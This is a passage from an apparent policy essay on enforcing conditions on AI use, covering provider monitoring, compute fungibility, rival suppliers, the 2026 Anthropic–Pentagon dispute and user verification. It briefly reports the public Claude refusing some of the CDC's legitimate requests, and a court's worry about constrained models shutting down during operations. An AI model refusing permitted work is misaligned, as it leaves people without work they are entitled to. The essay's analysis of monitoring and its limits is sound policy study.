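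Dijkstra also found that donors must be willing to withhold the money, and that this seems especially hard when one government is paying another. The World Bank partly avoids this problem. According to ECG, the network of development banks' evaluation offices, the Bank's reform loans now require the borrower to complete the agreed actions before the board approves the loan, so the Bank doesn't have to stop a payment if the government does nothing. A government can still reverse a reform once it has been paid. ECG judges that this general kind of lending has been effective and has improved. That is a more favorable assessment than most academics give, but ECG's members evaluate their own banks.

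The network also credits borrowers' growing commitment to the reforms, which fits what Dollar and Svensson found. Guillaumont and colleagues describe interviews in small island states where some governments had welcomed conditions because they could blame donors for unpopular reforms they privately wanted. The same review reports that an American agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, had some success rewarding countries for reducing corruption, but the gains came mostly in countries with relatively little corruption and weakened over time.

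Conditions on aid thus seem to work best with governments that are already half willing, so they offer less hope of restraining a determined abuser. Iraq is the clearest exception in the table. Its government never wanted the inspectors, who succeeded only after a military defeat and under UN sanctions that caused terrible hardship for ordinary Iraqis.

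## Whether conditions on the use of AI can be enforced

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq could take samples and search buildings. AI leaves less to inspect, because the same model on the same chips can summarise both patients' notes and protesters' messages. If a provider forbids a government to use its model to track dissidents, the provider's chances of noticing and stopping a breach depend mainly on where the model runs.

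### What a giver can see and stop

Every request to a hosted service passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can log each account's requests, search the log for forbidden uses, refuse particular requests and close accounts. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

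A log contains the words of a request but often not its purpose. A request to match two lists of names and addresses could come from a vaccination team or from the secret police. The provider also may not know who is asking. If a local software company builds a records system on the provider's API and sells it to five ministries, the provider sees one customer. After the export order of June 2026, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that foreign users could reach a restricted model indirectly, through their employers' internal tools or automated agents. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions" rather than only for foreign users, as LBC reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. A provider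 can therefore stop hosted access within hours, but may struggle to stop it only for the people it means to exclude.

If a copy of the model runs in the recipient's own data centre, the provider sees only what the contract allows. The contract might require monitoring software on the machines and let an auditor read its reports. Otherwise, the provider knows little beyond which version it delivered. It can't switch that copy off, but it can withhold technical help and the next version.

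The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who is running it. The licence can forbid surveillance, but enforcing it against a government requires someone to discover the breach, perhaps from a leak, and then sue, quite possibly in that government's own courts. A licence is unlikely to deter the secret police, though it may deter a company with foreign customers and a reputation to protect.

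A supplier of chips can count them on delivery and later check that they are still in the agreed building, but these checks don't show what the chips are computing. A supplier that rents out computing time instead can see how much each customer uses and can cut a customer off. A donor of money can audit the invoices.

| What the giver provides | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Requests, answers and accounts, but often not purposes | Single requests, accounts or the whole service |
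| Copy in the recipient's data centre | Whatever the contract allows | Technical help and later versions |
| Open weights | Almost nothing | Nothing, except through a lawsuit |
| Chips | Number and perhaps location | Later deliveries and repairs |
| Money | Invoices and accounts | Later payments |

### The cost of being watched

Conditions on use are easiest to enforce when the provider can read every request, but this form of access also exposes the recipient most. A clinic's requests describe its patients' illnesses, and a finance ministry's requests may reveal how much it would concede in a loan negotiation. The provider's home government might order the company to hand over these requests, so monitoring meant to protect citizens from their own government may also expose them to a foreign government.

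Automated monitoring reduces the amount that people have to read, but can still leave them many harmless requests to check. Suppose a country's public services send a million requests a month, of which 100 are abusive. Software catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 abusive requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. Staff at a foreign company would have to read thousands of innocent people's records to find the 95.

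Looking for patterns across an account works better than judging single requests, because a police unit that tracks dissidents will make many suspicious requests, while a clinic will set off a few false alarms. The software and logs could stay inside the country, with only monthly totals for each account sent out. If one account's totals looked wrong, an auditor trusted by both sides could open only that account. Some abuse would escape notice, but that is a reasonable trade-off for leaving nearly all patients' records unread. Closer monitoring could be justified for an interior ministry's accounts than for a school's.

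The Pentagon has far more privacy when it uses Claude than a health ministry that uses the public API. Software on the Pentagon's version records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. A powerful customer may therefore be watched much less than a weak one, even though it can do much more damage.

### Moving compute from one use to another

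Compute can be as fungible as aid money. Suppose a state owns 40 units of compute and plans to use 30 for clinics and 10 for surveillance. A provider then gives it 30 units for clinics only. The state runs the clinics on the donated units and moves its own 30 units to surveillance. The provider sees only medical work in its logs, even though the gift has raised the compute for surveillance from 10 units to 40 and left the clinics with the same 30.

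A state can move at most the amount it would have used for the permitted purpose anyway, or the size of the gift if that is smaller. If it planned c units for clinics and receives G units, it can move at most min(c, G). The table shows this limit for three states that each receive 30 units for clinics.

| Compute of its own | Planned for clinics | Planned for surveillance | Clinics after the gift | Surveillance after the gift, at most |
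|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A state with no compute of its own has none to shift to prohibited uses, though it could redirect any money it had set aside to rent compute for its clinics. Use conditions therefore restrict the poorest states most and may hardly restrain a government that already has data centres, which is probably better equipped to spy on its people. The conditions are still worth keeping, since a dissident in a very poor country deserves protection too. But a provider shouldn't assume that a government has become less repressive because its usage logs show no violations.

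The numbers are for a government that wants as much surveillance as its compute allows. In practice, a government may lack the cameras, data or analysts to use another 30 units for surveillance, or it may prefer to use them for schools.

A provider that gives a state's clinics 30 units of compute could require the state to keep its own 30 units there, so that the clinics have 60. To check this, the provider would have to inspect machines it didn't supply, and few governments would let a foreign company do so. Giving the compute to clinics that the government had no plans to serve would be less intrusive, because the gift wouldn't replace any government compute.

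### What rival suppliers do to a condition

A recipient can also refuse a condition and go to another supplier. Suppose a provider's system is worth C to a government that can use it freely, the best system available without the condition is worth U, and the government would lose k by obeying. It will obey only if C − k is at least U. Otherwise it will switch and lose C − U, the difference in value between the two systems, which is the most a condition can make it lose.

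Suppose the conditional system is worth 100 to the government, 80 for its use in clinics and 20 for surveillance, while the best alternative is worth 85, 70 for clinics and 15 for surveillance. The provider then bans surveillance. If the government must choose a single supplier, it switches, because obeying the ban would leave it with 80 and the alternative gives it 85. The ban leaves the government 15 worse off and makes the clinics worse, without protecting anyone from surveillance.

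Governments can usually use both systems, however. The government in this example would keep the better system in its clinics and run surveillance on the alternative, for a total of 95, only 5 less than without the ban. Surveillance would continue with a somewhat weaker tool, which may spare some people, and patients would lose nothing. This is a good argument for narrow conditions, because a provider that demanded a promise not to use anyone's AI for surveillance would push the government towards its rival, and the clinics would lose the better system.

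Open-weight models narrow the gap because they trail the best closed models by only months, and China also offers developing countries cheap or free models. The gap could be close to zero for sorting messages or matching names, where last year's model may be good enough, but it is wider for defending a bank against new attacks.

The cost of switching to another model makes a condition harder to escape, especially for a poor state. Suppliers could also act together, as nuclear exporters did after India's nuclear test in 1974. But an agreement between AI suppliers would only affect models they had not yet released, and governments could keep using weights they had already downloaded.

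### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US military to two conditions on its use of Claude. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which means letting AI kill without human control. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, which it reached through other companies' platforms. The terms were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

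In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other suppliers. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a law on essential production to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

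Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, though his lawyers later conceded that the statute gave no basis for this order. The Associated Press noted in *Judge* (2026) that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

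The government holds that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. One official said that Anthropic had expected the military to phone in real time if it needed an exception. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. This concern is serious because a commander under fire can't wait for a company's lawyers.

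Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, and says it never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer addresses much of the government's concern, because a customer who dislikes a condition can buy from someone else, and disliking the condition doesn't justify punishing the seller.

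The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation did not meet the requirements of the procurement law Hegseth cited. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

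On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed several panels that sided with the government.

### How little the supplier knew

Anthropic could not have enforced its two conditions by technical means. According to evidence before Judge Lin that the government did not rebut, the company can't see the Pentagon's requests, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The restrictions existed only in the contract. In mid-March a Pentagon official told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from new versions.

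The claim about new versions is more plausible. Anthropic shapes each model's behaviour in training, and the appeals court observed that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that wants current AI has to keep getting new versions from its supplier. This gives the supplier some influence over what later models will do, but no way to stop an abuse that is already happening. The customer also tests every new version before using it.

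On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that it killed more than 150 people, including an estimated 120 children, and that investigators concluded the missile was probably American. The US military was choosing targets with Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that used Claude among other tools. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

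In June Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic had no access to the system and did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei may have been relying on the Pentagon's general rules, but he had no way to check whether anyone had followed them.

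Nobody has shown publicly that Claude helped select the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Even someone who knew every detail of the strikes might not have found a breach. Anthropic's condition concerned weapons that kill without human control, so a strike would have complied with it even if a tired officer had approved a bad target after a brief look. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once and had probably approved some targets in advance, but the pace makes it doubtful that every review was careful. A condition that requires a human decision needs to specify how much time and information the human must have, and somebody has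 to be able to check that the human had both.

After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, the Pentagon cited the question as evidence that the company couldn't be trusted. Anthropic had no logs, so asking was among the few ways it could learn how Claude was used. A supplier that wants to enforce conditions should therefore include in the initial contract a right to ask about use and a duty to answer.

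The dispute also shows how little leverage one supplier has over a rich customer with other choices. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's contract in an afternoon, while Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the Pentagon couldn't replace the software that quickly. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the strikes after Trump's order, and Hegseth wanted the service to continue for up to six months. In theory, that dependence gave Anthropic some power, but Anthropic couldn't have used it because it had no way to switch off the deployed models.

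Malawi's government could do little harm to an American company by blacklisting it and could not force it to supply a model. It would also probably use a hosted service, where the provider can see requests and close accounts. So a provider could enforce the same two conditions against Malawi far more easily than against the United States. If the provider did this while the US government refused the conditions, Malawians could fairly complain of a double standard, although the conditions might still protect them.

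### Verifying users instead of judging states

Many of these difficulties come from treating a whole state as the user. A provider could instead reserve the riskiest capabilities for individual people and institutions it has verified. Everyone else would get the ordinary service without verification.

Checking who users are suits dual-use capabilities, because a provider that can't tell a hospital's security officer from a thief has to refuse both or help both. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the public version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies to give the agency a model suited to its work. A health ministry in a poor country might meet the same refusals and have no contact at the provider who could help.

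Suppose 10,000 people ask for an advanced security tool, and 100 of them are criminals. Refusing everyone would deny the tool to 9,900 legitimate users, while accepting everyone would give it to all 100 criminals. If verification admits 90% of the legitimate users and 5% of the criminals, 8,910 legitimate users and five criminals get the tool, and 990 legitimate users are wrongly excluded. Those excluded would probably come disproportionately from poor countries, where applicants are less likely to have a known employer or be listed on a professional register that a foreign company can check.

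A guaranteed floor could fund that checking. A regional body could vouch for hospital engineers and national response teams, and rejected applicants could appeal. A credential could confirm that its holder works in hospital security without giving a name, and the provider would need detailed logs only for the restricted capabilities. If the provider found misuse, it could withdraw one person's credential without cutting off the rest of the hospital.

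Whether a scheme restricts people by their state or by their work depends on what the provider verifies. LBC reported that during the June 2026 shutdown Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. A scheme based on passports would exclude a Malawian hospital engineer because of where she was born, so it would in effect be a condition on states. Verifying a person's work instead would avoid this.

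Governments shouldn't have sole control of the credentials either. A ministry could approve its secret police and reject doctors from an unpopular minority or journalists who need to protect their files. Letting professional associations and regional bodies vouch for people too would make such abuse harder.

Identity verification keeps out criminals much better than it restrains governments. An officer in the secret police has a real employer and an official email address, so he would easily pass an identity check. The provider can refuse his agency a credential, but the ordinary service may be all he needs to sort a list of protesters. To catch that, the provider would still have to monitor how the agency uses its accounts, which is impossible if the agency runs its own copy of a model.
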